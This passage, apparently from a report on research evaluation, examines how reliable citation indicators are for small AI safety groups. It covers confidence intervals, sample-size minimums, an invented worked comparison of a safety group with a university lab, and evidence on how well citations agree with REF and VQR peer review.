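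Bournemouth University's research blog reposted the experiment after a leak from the University of Manchester suggested that it might use this indicator to help identify the academics most at risk of redundancy. A historian there wrote that about 65 people in a pool of about 140 would lose their jobs. The blog described the indicator as questionable for sets of fewer than 10,000 papers, and many historians have far fewer papers than the smallest sample in Rowlands's experiment.

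### Which intervals to trust

A 95% interval is useful only if it is wide enough to contain the true average about 95% of the time. Thelwall and Fairclough checked this with simulated citation data, for which they could work out the true average. For each set of conditions, they generated 10,000 sets of papers and counted how often the interval contained that average.

Bootstrapped intervals for the mean normalized citation score passed when citations varied little, but could fail badly when they varied a lot, probably because of the blind spot described above. Thelwall and Fairclough advise against calculating intervals for this indicator unless the analyst can show that citations in the data vary little.

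Intervals for the score based on logarithms did much better. Bootstrapping was usually accurate, but became unsafe when the comparison set had fewer than about 1,000 papers, or 2,000 if citations varied a lot. A formula was almost always safe and, if anything, gave intervals that were too wide. A simplified version, which treats the field's average as exact, is

score ± *t* × *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the papers' log-based scores and *t* is about 2 unless *n* is very small. If *s* is 0.6, the margin is 0.25 for 25 papers and 0.12 for 100, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many papers.

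This is a good reason to prefer the log-based score for small groups. However, the simulated groups had between 25 and 500 papers, so the formula may not work as well for a group with a dozen. It may also fail when the comparison set has fewer than 500 papers and citations vary a lot, which could easily happen if an analyst compares a group only with closely related work on AI control.

### Is a complete list a sample?

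Some bibliometricians object to any use of confidence intervals for citation indicators. They argue that pollsters need a margin of error because they question a thousand people to learn about millions, but an evaluator who has all 20 of a group's papers and finds that they average 1.4 has nothing left to estimate.

Thelwall (2017), in *Confidence intervals for normalised citation counts*, accepts this logic but argues that evaluators, such as a funder deciding on a renewal, usually want to know a group's capability. This is the kind of research the group tends to produce under similar conditions, and the papers it has written are a sample of those it might have written. Even outstanding researchers cannot make every idea succeed. Thelwall notes that the papers of Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate, have between 0 and 3,572 citations each.

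The objection is right when a funder only wants to know how many citations a group received. It is weaker when the funder wants to know whether the group's past work was good, because a citation count also depends on thousands of decisions by other authors, editors and referees. It fails when the funder wants to predict the group's future work.

But the reply assumes that a group has a stable capability to measure. Thelwall tested this with the output of ten countries in 36 large journals from 1996 to 2014, making 123,120 comparisons between a 95% interval from one year and the score from a later year. For papers written entirely within one country, between 72% and 90% of scores fell inside the previous year's interval, depending on the country. If nothing had changed and both years had equally many papers, only about 83% should fall inside, rather than 95%, because the later score is also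 uncertain. The share fell as the gap between years grew, as expected if capability changes slowly.

Intervals can also prevent overreaction. Japan's score in one astronomy journal was far below the world average in 1996 and above it in 1997. Policymakers who saw the wide intervals would have known not to read much into either figure.

The evidence is much weaker for small groups. Thelwall studied countries partly because departments and research groups were probably not stable enough. If two of a safety group's eight researchers leave, the group's capability may change suddenly, whereas losing two researchers would hardly affect a country's.

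Standard intervals also assume that each paper's luck is independent. A small group may have a single research agenda, so that all its papers do well if the topic becomes fashionable and badly if it does not. If this shared luck gives the scores an average correlation of *r*, then *n* papers are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* at just 0.1, 20 papers are worth about 7. Thelwall thinks the problem is usually not critical in practice, but the test behind that view used whole countries. For small safety groups, the true uncertainty is probably greater than any standard interval suggests.

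### The minimums in use

Australia's former national assessment system, ERA, did not assess units with fewer than 50 outputs. Glänzel and Moed suggested the same number in 2013 as a rule of thumb for treating averages as roughly normally distributed, and got acceptable results with about 100 papers in a Belgian example. In 1994, Seglen found a good correlation between the citations to Norwegian biomedical researchers' articles and the impact of the journals only by pooling 50 to 100 articles. Andersen and Haustein found much more variation among journals with fewer than 50 papers than among larger ones.

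Few safety groups come close to these figures. In Riedel and Deibel's database, safety organisations average about four papers and reports a year. MATS is an exception, but it is a training programme with hundreds of past participants. Many university labs would also fall short. The lab in the earlier productivity example, with a fractional count of 10 papers a year, would need 20 years to reach 200.

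Whether a minimum is sensible depends on how often the evaluator can afford to be wrong. Suppose two groups have true averages of 1.4 and 1.0, and each has *n* papers. If σ² is the variance of individual papers' scores, the probability of ranking the better group first is roughly

*p* = Φ(0.4 / √(2σ²/*n*)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. A variance of 0.5 for the average of 20 papers implies that σ² is 10. This is a cautious choice, since all ten universities in the 2020 experiment exceeded it.

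| Papers per group | Source of the figure | Years to reach it at four papers a year | Chance of ranking the better group first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Smallest sample in the 2020 experiment | 5 | 66% |
| 50 | ERA's threshold | 12.5 | 74% |
| 100 | Upper end of the technical literature | 25 | 81% |
| 200 | Minimum suggested in 2020 | 50 | 90% |

A 66% chance may be good enough to decide which applications to read first. The closure decision discussed earlier needs more than 90%, which would take more papers than any ordinary safety group will ever have.

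The UK's REF has a minimum based on staff rather than papers. Universities normally had to submit all their eligible researchers, but in REF 2021 they could ask the REF director in advance for an exception for "very small units". REF 2029 (2025) dropped "on an exceptional basis" from its description of the process and presents the new version as an "optional flexibility" for universities that would rather not submit a small unit. Fairbairn (2026), the REF director, announced in *ARMA REF Forum* that the staff limit would rise, so more units would qualify.

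The exception exists mainly to save work, since REF panels read the outputs and do not need a stable citation average. Before REF 2021, GuildHE, which represents smaller institutions, objected that the exception would leave potentially excellent research unrecognised and could cover most of the smallest institutions' submissions. Reading the outputs does not remove every difficulty either. GuildHE later complained that panels had taken quite different approaches to small submissions in past exercises.

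A minimum based on size excludes small groups even if their work is strong. *Is there a relation between size and scientific performance of research groups?* (Cabezas-Clavijo, Jiménez-Contreras and Delgado López-Cózar, 2013) studied 258 groups at the University of Murcia in Spain. Larger groups had more papers and citations in total, but outside the social sciences, there was no statistical evidence that size affected papers per member or normalized citations. The study covers only one university, and noisy data could hide a modest effect, so it doesn't settle the question. Still, a funder has no good reason to treat "too few papers to score" as a low score, and would do better to read the papers.

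### Getting by with fewer papers

The simplest remedy is to count more years. A group that writes four papers a year has 12 after three years and 24 after six, and doubling the number of papers cuts the standard error by about 30%. But the longer period includes work by people who may have left, and many safety groups have not existed for six years.

Pooling several groups' papers helps if the question is about all the groups together. A funder with 17 grantees could pass the 200-paper mark within a few years by combining their papers. It could then learn whether its portfolio as a whole gets more attention than the field's average, but not which grants to renew.

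A compromise is to pull each group's score towards the average of all groups, more strongly if the group has few papers. The weight on the group's own score is

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*),

where τ² is the variance of the groups' true averages. If τ² is 0.25 and σ² is 10, a group with 20 papers gets a weight of one-third. A score of 2.5 then becomes 1.5 if the average of all groups is 1. This avoids rewarding luck, but it also makes a truly exceptional small group look more ordinary than it is.

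Andersen and Haustein found that medians were no more stable than means, even though a famous paper that skews the mean cannot distort the median. In a short list, the median depends on the one or two papers in the middle, and it can jump when one of them changes.

The same study found that percentile indicators, such as the top-10% share, are considerably more stable than means or medians. They are still imprecise for a small group. An exactly average group has 10% of its papers in the top 10% in the long run, but among any 20 papers it has a 12% chance of having none there (a measured share of 0%) and a 13% chance of having four or more (a share of at least 20%).

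The log-based score probably needs the fewest papers. The table gives the estimated number each group would need if one group's papers typically get twice as many citations as an average group's and the lead must be at least twice its standard error. These estimates use the variances given above and assume that papers are independent.

| Indicator | Better group compared with average group | Papers needed per group |
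|---|---|---|
| Mean normalized citation score | 2 and 1 | At least 80 |
| Top-10% share | 24% and 10% | About 55 |
| Log-based score | 1.35 and 1 | About 24 |

A group with four papers a year would have 24 after six years. But a twofold difference is large, and the number of papers needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. If one group's papers typically got 25% more citations than the other's, even the log-based score would need about 230 papers from each group.

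## A worked comparison of a small safety group and a university lab

The two groups in this section are invented, but their numbers are plausible. An evaluator wants to compare them over the same three years.

Group A is a small safety group with 8 researchers. A citation database lists 12 of its papers, 7 of them written with one partner organisation that did half the work. The group also wrote 14 reports and forum posts that are not in the database. Lab B is a university lab with 20 researchers, including doctoral students. The database lists 60 of its papers, 30 of them written with one partner that did half the work. The lab also wrote 3 reports that are not in the database. The database therefore covers 46% of A's output (12 of 26 works) and 95% of B's (60 of 63).

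### Papers per researcher

With fractional counting, a paper shared equally with one partner counts as half a paper:

- A: 5 + 7 × 0.5 = 8.5 papers, and 8.5 / 8 = 1.06 per researcher
- B: 30 + 30 × 0.5 = 45 papers, and 45 / 20 = 2.25 per researcher

B's researchers seem to be more than twice as productive. But the order changes if the evaluator adds the works outside the database and counts each one as a paper:

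- A: (8.5 + 14) / 8 = 2.81 per researcher
- B: (45 + 3) / 20 = 2.40 per researcher

Neither version is very sensible. The first treats A's reports as worthless, and the second treats a forum post as equal to a conference paper. If *w* is the value of an average report or post, measured in papers, A is ahead when

(8.5 + 14*w*) / 8 > (45 + 3*w*) / 20,

which works out to *w* > 0.74. So the question is whether A's reports and posts are worth about three-quarters of a paper each, and the evaluator has to read some of them to find out. Suppose 4 of the 14 are substantial reports worth a full paper each, and the other 10 are short posts worth a tenth of a paper. A then gets (8.5 + 5) / 8 = 1.69, and B stays ahead.

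### Citations per paper

The normalized citation scores of A's 12 papers, compared with AI papers in general, are

9.0, 2.4, 1.6, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1.

A's scores add up to 17.0, so its mean is 17.0 / 12 = 1.42. B's scores add up to 72.0, so its mean is 72.0 / 60 = 1.20. A is ahead by 0.22. Dividing the same totals by staff instead of papers puts B ahead, with 72.0 / 20 = 3.6 per researcher against 17.0 / 8 = 2.1 for A.

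More than half of A's total comes from one paper. Without it, A's mean is 8.0 / 11 = 0.73. A fair comparison also removes B's best paper, and B still has the higher mean. B's scores have a standard deviation of 2.4, so its top paper can score at most about 19.6, and the other 59 must average at least (72.0 − 19.6) / 59 = 0.89.

B also has the higher median score, at 0.60. A's is 0.55, midway between the 0.6 and 0.5 of its sixth and seventh papers. Both medians are below the world average of 1, but so are most papers' scores. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that normalized scores follow nearly the same lognormal curve in fields as different as aerospace engineering and developmental biology. The logarithms of the scores have a variance of about 1.3. For the scores to average 1, the logarithms must average −1.3/2 = −0.65, so the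 median paper scores e^(−0.65), or 0.52. The median paper from either group therefore scores slightly higher than the median paper in its field.

The same curve converts each of A's scores to a percentile. The top paper is in the 99th percentile, the two weakest are in the 7th, and the average of all 12 is 51. A is 42% above the world average by one measure but almost exactly in the middle by another. The curve is only a rough guide, because Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested it on a larger scale and found "quite some exceptions".

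A leads again on the top-10% share, with 2 of 12 papers (16.7%) against B's 8 of 60 (13.3%). On Radicchi and colleagues' curve, a paper needs a score of about 2.25 to reach the top 10%, so A's second paper, with 2.4, barely qualifies. If papers in the field average 16 citations, the threshold is 36 citations and this paper has 38. With three fewer citations, A's share would fall to 1 of 12 (8.3%).

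The Leiden Ranking excludes authors' citations of their own work. Waltman and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference for most universities. But for A, excluding three self-citations to one paper might be enough to halve its top-10% share, although the threshold would also fall slightly.

### Joint papers and the choice of field

The means above give joint papers full weight, whereas the Leiden Ranking's preferred method would give each of A's joint papers half weight. The result then depends on which papers A shared:

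- If they are its seven most cited, A's mean is (0.5 × 16.0 + 1.0) / 8.5 = 1.06.
- If they are its seven least cited, A's mean is (14.9 + 0.5 × 2.1) / 8.5 = 1.88.

Suppose B's joint papers have the same average score as its other papers, so its mean stays at 1.20. A could then be clearly behind B or far ahead of it, depending on whether full or fractional counting is used. The counting method can also matter for large institutions. In the 2011/2012 ranking, Lille 2 University of Health and Law had a top-10% share of 15.6% with full counting and 9.9% with fractional counting.

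The choice of reference set has a similar effect. In ETO's first analysis, safety articles averaged 33 citations and all AI articles averaged 16. If the evaluator compares A's papers with safety articles instead of all AI articles, A's mean falls to 1.42 × 16/33 = 0.69. B is then well ahead at 1.20 if its papers are still compared with all AI articles, as might happen if the database files them under machine learning. But if B also works on safety, its papers belong in the same reference set as A's, so its mean falls to 1.20 × 16/33 = 0.58 and A is ahead again.

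The size of the drop depends on which averages the evaluator uses. With ETO's later average of 28 citations for safety articles, A's mean would be 0.81. An evaluator could also compare A only with American research. In ETO's newest data, for 2019 to 2024, American safety articles average 48.1 citations and American AI articles average 33.9. If A's original scores had used the American AI average, switching to the American safety average would lower its mean from 1.42 to 1.00.

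### The results side by side

| Measure | Group A | Lab B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed papers | 12 | 60 | B |
| Papers per researcher, full counting | 1.50 | 3.00 | B |
| Papers per researcher, fractional counting | 1.06 | 2.25 | B |
| The same, with reports and posts included | 2.81 | 2.40 | A |
| Normalized citations per researcher | 2.1 | 3.6 | B |
| Mean normalized citation score | 1.42 | 1.20 | A |
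| Mean without each group's top paper | 0.73 | At least 0.89 | B |
| Median normalized score | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean with joint papers at half weight | 1.06 to 1.88 | 1.20 | Either |
| Mean, A compared with safety and B with all AI | 0.69 | 1.20 | B |
| Mean, both compared with safety | 0.69 | 0.58 | A |
| Top-10% share | 16.7% | 13.3% | A |
| Top-10% share if A's second paper had three fewer citations | 8.3% | 13.3% | B |

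B leads in eight of the thirteen rows, but this tally means little because several rows are variations on the same measure. An evaluator could make A look better by reporting only the mean score and the top-10% share, which are standard indicators, or make B look better by reporting only papers per researcher and the median, which are just as easy to defend.

### Whether the gap in citations is real

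The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of papers. A's scores have a standard deviation of 2.38, so:

- A: 2.38 / √12 = 0.69
- B: 2.4 / √60 = 0.31
- Gap between them: √(0.69² + 0.31²) = 0.75

The gap of 0.22 is less than a third of its standard error, so luck could easily explain it. To pass the usual 5% significance test, the gap would need to be at least 1.96 × 0.75 = 1.48, which means A would need a mean of about 2.7.

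Resampling leads to the same conclusion. The chance that a resample of A's list leaves out the top paper is (11/12)¹², or 35%, and those resamples average only 0.73. A's 95% stability interval runs from about 0.45 to 2.9. B's runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.8, entirely inside A's. A single paper can widen a large institution's interval too. The University of Göttingen, which had one hugely cited article, had an interval from 1.06 to 3.95 in the Leiden Ranking.

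The same gap would mean much more between two typical universities. Universities in the Leiden Ranking averaged about 9,000 publications each, and those ranked 200th and 300th by mean score differed by less than 0.1. A gap of 0.22 in that part of the table would span well over a hundred places.

Leydesdorff, Bornmann and Mingers (2017), in *Statistical Significance and Effect Sizes of Differences among Research Universities*, give a test for the difference between two top-10% shares:

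*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of papers, and *p* is the share for both groups together. A difference is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. They compared Leiden University, with 6,368 papers and a share of 13.8%, with the University of Amsterdam, with 8,519 papers and 14.5%. The result was 1.21 in Amsterdam's favour, so even with thousands of papers the difference was not significant.

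For A and B, *p* is 10/72 and *z* is only 0.30. However, A has too few papers for the test. *Which cities produce excellent papers worldwide more than can be expected?* (2011) treats a similar test as legitimate only if at least five top-10% papers are expected, and A's expected number is 1.2. An exact calculation avoids this problem. If ten of the 72 papers were picked at random as the top papers, A would have two or more of them 53% of the time, so its lead could easily be due to chance.

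Some bibliometricians object to these tests as well as to confidence intervals. Leydesdorff and colleagues quote Waltman, one of the Leiden Ranking's designers, who thought statistical inference would probably cause "confusion and misunderstandings". The ranking's website instead advises readers to ignore small differences. Leydesdorff and colleagues reply that without statistics, readers can judge only by intuition which differences are small. The reply is persuasive for groups like A, because someone used to university rankings would probably not consider 0.22 small.

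### How many papers would settle it

If both groups had *n* papers and a standard deviation of 2.4, the gap would reach 1.96 standard errors when

*n* = 2 × 2.4² × (1.96 / 0.22)² ≈ 900.

Even 900 papers is an optimistic estimate, because if the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, luck will push the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. *Sampling Issues in Bibliometric Analysis* (Williams and Bornmann, 2014) recommends working out in advance how many papers a study needs, and most of its examples require an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To meet that standard, the evaluator has to replace 1.96 with 2.80, which raises the requirement to about 1,900 papers per group. At four papers a year, A would take 225 years to reach 900 and 475 years to reach 1,900.

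Percentiles need fewer papers. By Williams and Bornmann's calculations, 264 papers are enough to detect that a group is 5 points away from the average of 50, and 68 are enough for a difference of 10 points. With 12 papers, the difference would have to be about 25 points. A's average is only 1 point above 50, so its percentiles cannot show that it is better or worse than average.

### What an evaluator can properly report

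Only one difference in the table, indexed papers per researcher, is probably too large to be luck. A has 8 of the 28 researchers, so at equal productivity we would expect it to have about 21 of the 72 papers. If papers appeared independently, it would have 12 or fewer only about 2% of the time. The difference does not show that A's staff do less work, because the count leaves out more than half of what they wrote.

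An evaluator could fairly tell a funder the following:

Lab B published about twice as many indexed papers per researcher as Group A. Group A also wrote 14 reports and posts that the database does not cover, and it would be ahead of Lab B if these were worth, on average, at least three-quarters of a paper each. One of Group A's papers has nine times the average number of citations for its field and year. The citation data do not show which group's papers get more attention.

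The evaluator should attach the whole table so that the funder can see how much the comparison depends on the counting rule and the reference set. Waltman and colleagues advise readers of rankings to compare scores instead of ranks, but here even the scores would mislead. A's mean score is 18% higher than B's, and a funder who read this would reasonably conclude that A does better research. Thelwall and Fairclough warn against that conclusion even when a gap is statistically significant.

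The evaluator would learn more in a day by reading A's most cited paper and a few of A's reports than by calculating a fourteenth row.

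## How well the numbers agree with expert judgement

A comparison between a bibliometric indicator and expert judgement should match the decision the indicator will inform. A funder choosing between groups needs to know whether a group's citation score agrees with the average grade experts give its papers. Citation scores could be wrong for many individual papers and still rank the groups correctly, as long as the errors even out within each group.

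UK panels have graded university research since 1986. Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, reviewed three decades of comparisons between those grades and citations. Most comparisons found correlations of around 0.7, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Some people thought this was high enough to replace panels with citations, while others thought it was too low.

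### Single papers

The largest test on individual papers appears in *The Metric Tide* (2015), a supplement to Wilsdon's review by analysts at the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which distributed the research money at the time. They matched the REF 2014 grades of 149,670 outputs, 78% of the total, to 15 indicators. Panels had graded each output from one star (nationally recognised) to four stars (world-leading), or left it unclassified.

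Normalized citations had a correlation of only 0.28 with the experts' grades. The best indicator, a measure of journal prestige, reached 0.34, and the number of tweets reached 0.09. The correlation for normalized citations was much weaker for newer papers, falling from 0.38 for papers from 2008 to 0.17 for papers from 2013. This again puts young safety groups at a disadvantage, because their work is recent.

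To make the correlation of 0.38 more concrete, the analysts used citations to guess which of the 2008 papers had four stars. They flagged the most cited papers for their field, about as many as had earned four stars. Half of the flagged papers had four stars, compared with the 24% expected from random guessing, and they included just under half of all four-star papers. In computer science, 57% of the flagged papers had four stars.

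When the analysts used a stricter threshold and flagged only the 1% most cited papers, 71% of the papers they flagged were four-star, but they missed three-quarters of all four-star papers and 90% of those in computer science. An extremely high citation count is therefore decent evidence that a panel would rate a paper highly, but the lack of one is hardly evidence that it wouldn't.

Two smaller findings matter for safety groups. Papers with and without citation data had different chances of a top grade, even in subjects where nearly all papers had data. An evaluator who has scores for 12 of a group's 26 works therefore cannot assume that the other 14 are of similar quality. Unclassified outputs from 2008 also averaged more normalized citations than three-star outputs, 4.5 against 2.8. Some may have attracted citations from critics, but panels could also leave an output unclassified for other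 reasons, such as deciding that the submitting author had contributed too little.

Wilsdon's review cited these results in its case against replacing expert judgement with numbers.

### Whole departments

Traag and Waltman thought the review had tested citations at the wrong level. The REF exists to grade departments, and it publishes no grades for single papers. If citations overrate one of a department's papers and underrate another, the two errors cancel in the department's average.

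In economics, clinical medicine, physics, chemistry and public health, the share of each department's submitted papers that were among the 10% most cited had a correlation above 0.8 with the share that earned four stars.

They also wanted to know how much a department would gain or lose if the REF switched to citations, which a correlation does not reveal. For each subject they calculated *b*, the number of four-star papers per highly cited paper. In physics *b* was 0.49, so two highly cited papers were worth about one four-star paper. If *x* is a department's share of highly cited papers and *y* is its real share of four-star papers, then *bx* is the share that citations predict. The median absolute difference is

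MAD = median of |*bx* − *y*|,

in percentage points, and the median absolute percentage difference is

MAPD = median of |*bx* − *y*| / *y*.

Absolute error is a suitable measure when results affect reputation, because an error of 3 percentage points matters about as much to a department with 30% four-star papers as to one with 50%. Relative error is more suitable when they determine funding, because an error of £10,000 is serious for a department that receives £20,000 but trivial for one that receives £1 million.

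The table sets these results beside HEFCE's correlations for single papers from 2008.

| Subject | Correlation, single papers | Correlation, departments | MAD (points) | MAPD | Outputs in Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.58 | 0.86 | 2.8 | 12% | 95% |
| Clinical medicine | 0.64 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 15% | 95% |
| Public health | 0.45 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 16% | 90% |
| Computer science | 0.49 | 0.49 | 7.3 | 46% | 61% |

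The two studies used different databases and indicators, so the first two columns are only roughly comparable. Averaging over a department made citations agree much better with the panel in physics, clinical medicine and public health, but it made no difference in computer science, the subject closest to most AI safety research.

Averaging removes random noise but not systematic bias, and missing data are one likely source of bias in computer science. Only 72% of the subject's outputs were journal articles, compared with 96% or more in every other science and engineering subject. An analyst who relies on Web of Science therefore misses more of the work of a department that publishes mainly at conferences. Missing data cannot explain all of the error, though, because the typical error was still 9 points in biology, where Web of Science held 97% of the outputs.

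The good results for physics also depend on which papers the analyst counts. Elsevier, which owns Scopus, found correlations of only about 0.3 for physics and clinical medicine in the same exercise. Traag and Waltman think the main reason is that Elsevier counted everything a department had published, while they counted only what it had submitted. The universities had already chosen their best work to submit, so a good deal of human judgement went into the higher figure. An analyst who downloads a safety group's whole publication list from a database is, like Elsevier, counting papers without that selection.

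### Why total scores agree so well

Far higher correlations appear in this literature, but they often come from comparing totals. Mryglod and colleagues studied seven subjects in the UK's 2008 exercise. The correlation was about 0.9 in every subject when they multiplied both the panel's grade and the citation score by department size, but without that step it ranged from about 0.34 in history and engineering to about 0.6 in biology and chemistry. In 2017, Harzing found a correlation of 0.97 for whole universities, also using totals.

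A large department has more good papers and more citations than a small one, so the two totals rise together even if citations are useless as a guide to quality. Traag and Waltman demonstrated this by giving 1,000 imaginary institutions two unrelated random scores. When they multiplied both scores by the institution's size, the correlation was as high as 0.7 to 0.8.

The size of the effect depends on how much the institutions vary. Let *C* be the standard deviation of their sizes divided by the average size, and let *c* be the same ratio for each of the two scores. If the scores are unrelated to each other and to size, the correlation between the totals is

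*r* = *C*² / (*C*² + *c*²(1 + *C*²)).

When *c* is 0.3 and *C* is 1, as in a mix of small and very large institutions, *r* is 0.85. It falls to 0.48 when *C* is 0.3, and to 0 when all the institutions are the same size. Real data show the same pattern in mathematics, where the correlation was 0.96 for totals and 0.39 for shares.

Anyone who cites a correlation of 0.9 to defend an indicator for safety groups should say whether the correlation stays high after dividing by headcount, because a funder already knows which groups are large.

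### Predicting the results in advance

Most of these comparisons use grades that the researchers already had. In 2014, Mryglod and colleagues attempted a harder test by publishing predictions for the REF before its results came out. They used the departmental h-index, which showed some promise because it had agreed with the 2008 grades better than a normalized citation indicator had.

After the results appeared, they reported that the h-index had not accurately predicted the overall results and had not predicted which departments would rise or fall compared with 2008. An earlier analysis by Bishop had suggested that the h-index might work in psychology, but an indicator may fit one subject in one exercise partly by chance.

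The failure to predict changes is more worrying for a safety group's funder, who usually wants to know whether the group has improved since the last grant. Much of the agreement between citations and panels comes from departments that have been strong or weak for decades, which funders can identify without an indicator.

### How far reviewers agree with one another

All these studies treat the panel's grades as correct, although a second panel would have given somewhat different ones. Traag and Waltman wanted to compare how much citations disagree with a panel with how much two panels disagree with each other. Nobody had measured the disagreement between panels for the REF, so they modelled it.

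In the model, each paper has a true value *v*, and the panel sees

*p* = *v* × *ε*,

where *ε* is an error that averages 1. The paper gets four stars if *p* is above a fixed threshold. The logarithm of *v* has a variance of 1 within a department. For the logarithm of *ε*, Traag and Waltman tried a variance of 0.1, which represents a careful panel, and a variance of 1, which represents a panel whose errors vary as much as the papers do. They then simulated 1,000 repeats of the exercise.

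In many subjects, repeating the review typically changed a department's number of four-star papers by 10% to 15%. Using citations instead of reviewers in physics changed it by 12%, about as much as using a different panel would. The change was close to this level in clinical medicine and public health, but much larger in most other subjects.

The averages hide some large losses for individual departments. Grading by citations would have given the University of Oxford's physicists 22% fewer four-star papers than peer review did, whereas repeating the review with a careful panel would have changed their number by between −14% and +9%. Aberystwyth University would have had 255% more four-star papers, but its peer review result was also very uncertain, at about plus or minus 100%, as expected for a department with few top-graded papers.

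The model's weak point is that its errors are assumed. If real panels are more consistent than the careful panel in the model, citations are a poorer substitute for expert judgement than they seem, even in physics.

Panels may also agree with citations because they have looked at them. *Output Evaluation*, an account of how the REF 2014 computer science panel worked, describes scoring spreadsheets that listed each output's Scopus citations. The panel had also planned to use Google Scholar, but the organisers could not agree on a way to get the data in bulk, according to REF 2014's *Sub-panel 11*. Even so, computer science had one of the lower correlations between citations and panel scores among the sciences.

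When citations and panels disagree, the panel can be wrong. HEFCE found that in computer science, papers submitted by women were less likely to get four stars than papers with the same indicator values submitted by men. The panel may have been biased, or the indicators may have missed a real difference, and nobody can tell which without a third measure of quality that everyone trusts.

Traag and Waltman argued only that poor agreement between metrics and panels is a bad reason to keep the panels in subjects such as physics. They did not recommend replacing them. Better reasons to keep them include the harm that researchers may do when they chase citations, and the lack of citation data for some outputs. They also noted that REF 2014 cost about £246 million, of which only £19 million was panel members' time. Universities spent £212 million preparing their submissions, so abolishing the panels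 would save little unless universities also stopped selecting what to submit.

### The Italian dispute

Italy has better evidence on individual papers because its assessment agency, ANVUR, graded a random sample of journal articles using both bibliometric scores and reviewers. It did this to justify mixing the two methods in its VQR assessment for 2004 to 2010, which relied on bibliometric scores for many journal articles and on reviewers for other work.

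ANVUR measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is the share of papers on which the methods agree and *E* is the share on which they would agree by luck. If they agree on 50% of papers and luck alone would produce 30%, kappa is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. The version ANVUR used also gives partial credit for near misses.

ANVUR called the agreement good, but Baccini and De Nicolao re-examined the same results in 2016 and called it poor. Kappa was between 0.09 and 0.42 in every area except economics and statistics, where it was higher. Baccini and De Nicolao pointed out that the economics panel had followed a different procedure from the others and argued that its result was worthless. Bertocchi and colleagues, who had served on that panel and found fair to good agreement in a sample of 590 articles, published a defence.

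The critics have the stronger argument about single papers. A kappa of 0.3 or 0.4 means that many articles would have received a different grade under the other method. That is unfair if some researchers are graded by one method and some by the other. The reviewers could also see where each article had appeared, which probably pushed their grades towards the bibliometric ones, so the true agreement may be even lower.

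But Italian reviewers also disagreed with one another. In 2020, Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo analysed a similar sample from the next VQR and found that citations and reviewers agreed better on institutions than on single papers. In some fields, citations agreed with a reviewer about as well as two reviewers agreed with each other. This supports Traag and Waltman's UK finding, which relied on a model rather than real pairs of reviews.

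### What this means for a group of ten

Errors in both citation indicators and panel judgements cancel out less when there are fewer outputs to assess, so this effect alone doesn't justify using citations for large departments and panels for small groups. Under the REF 2029 rule, a group of ten would submit 25 outputs. The average submission to REF 2014 had 157 in physics and 86 in computer science.

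A rough calculation can test the argument. Let *q* be the share of papers that get four stars, and let *a* be the share of citation-based picks that the panel also picks. A paper adds to the gap between the two methods only if one picks it and the other does not, which happens for a fraction 2*q*(1 − *a*) of papers. If these mistakes are independent, the typical gap for *n* papers is

0.67 × √(2*q*(1 − *a*) / *n*).

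In REF 2014, *q* was 0.22, and the 2008 papers suggest that *a* is about 0.5. The table compares the result with the typical gap between two panels under Traag and Waltman's model, first with careful panels and then with careless ones.

| Number of outputs | Citations and a panel | Two panels |
|---|---|---|
| 157 (average physics department) | 2.5 points | 1.6 to 2.1 points |
| 86 (average computer science department) | 3.4 points | 2.1 to 2.9 points |
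| 25 (group of ten) | 6.3 points | 4.0 to 5.3 points |

As the number of outputs falls, the gap between citation scores and a panel's scores grows at the same rate as the gap between two panels. On this evidence, small size alone does not make citations worse relative to a panel, which weakens the usual argument for panels. For a group of ten, the citation score would typically differ from the panel's by one or two papers out of 25, and a second panel's score would typically differ from the first's by about one.

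However, the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and this assumption fails in computer science. The actual gap there was 7.3 points, more than twice the predicted 3.4, whereas in physics it was 2.8 points, close to the predicted 2.5. The excess in computer science is presumably systematic error, which does not shrink as the number of papers grows. If a group of ten had as much systematic error as the typical computer science department, its citation score would be off by about 9 points. That is equivalent to more than two papers, and the group might have only five or six four-star papers in total.

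The numbers for a safety group could easily have more systematic error than that, because the group's papers often share a topic and an audience and often appear outside journals.

Panels have systematic errors of their own. Three reviewers who all think that research on AI takeover is science fiction will mark down every paper a control group submits. But a funder can ask reviewers for their reasons and replace or add to them, while a group has only one citation record. If the grades of two readers have a correlation of *r*, and readers err independently, the average grades of two sets of *k* readers have a correlation of

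*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation between two readers' scores (*r*) is 0.4, averaging the scores of four readers raises reliability to 0.73. The main advantage of a panel for a small group is that careful reading takes little work. Four readers for each of 25 outputs means 100 readings, compared with 628 for the average physics department.

### Citation data in REF 2029

The final rules for REF 2029 give citations a minor role. Roberts (2026) explains in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* that the panels for medicine and the life sciences (Main Panel A) and for the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics (Main Panel B) will use citation data in different ways. No sub-panel in the arts and humanities will use the data, and only one in the social sciences will. That sub-panel is probably economics, the only social science on the organisers' earlier list of subjects that would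 receive citation counts.

Computer science belongs to Main Panel B, so its REF assessors can still consult citations. A safety funder would be wrong to treat that as an endorsement of citations, because they agreed poorly with the computer science panel's judgements in 2014.

Another rule, which would be more useful to copy, lets universities add a statement of up to 300 words to an output when the research and its contribution are not clear from the work itself. A safety group could use such a statement to explain that a ten-page test report used a new method.

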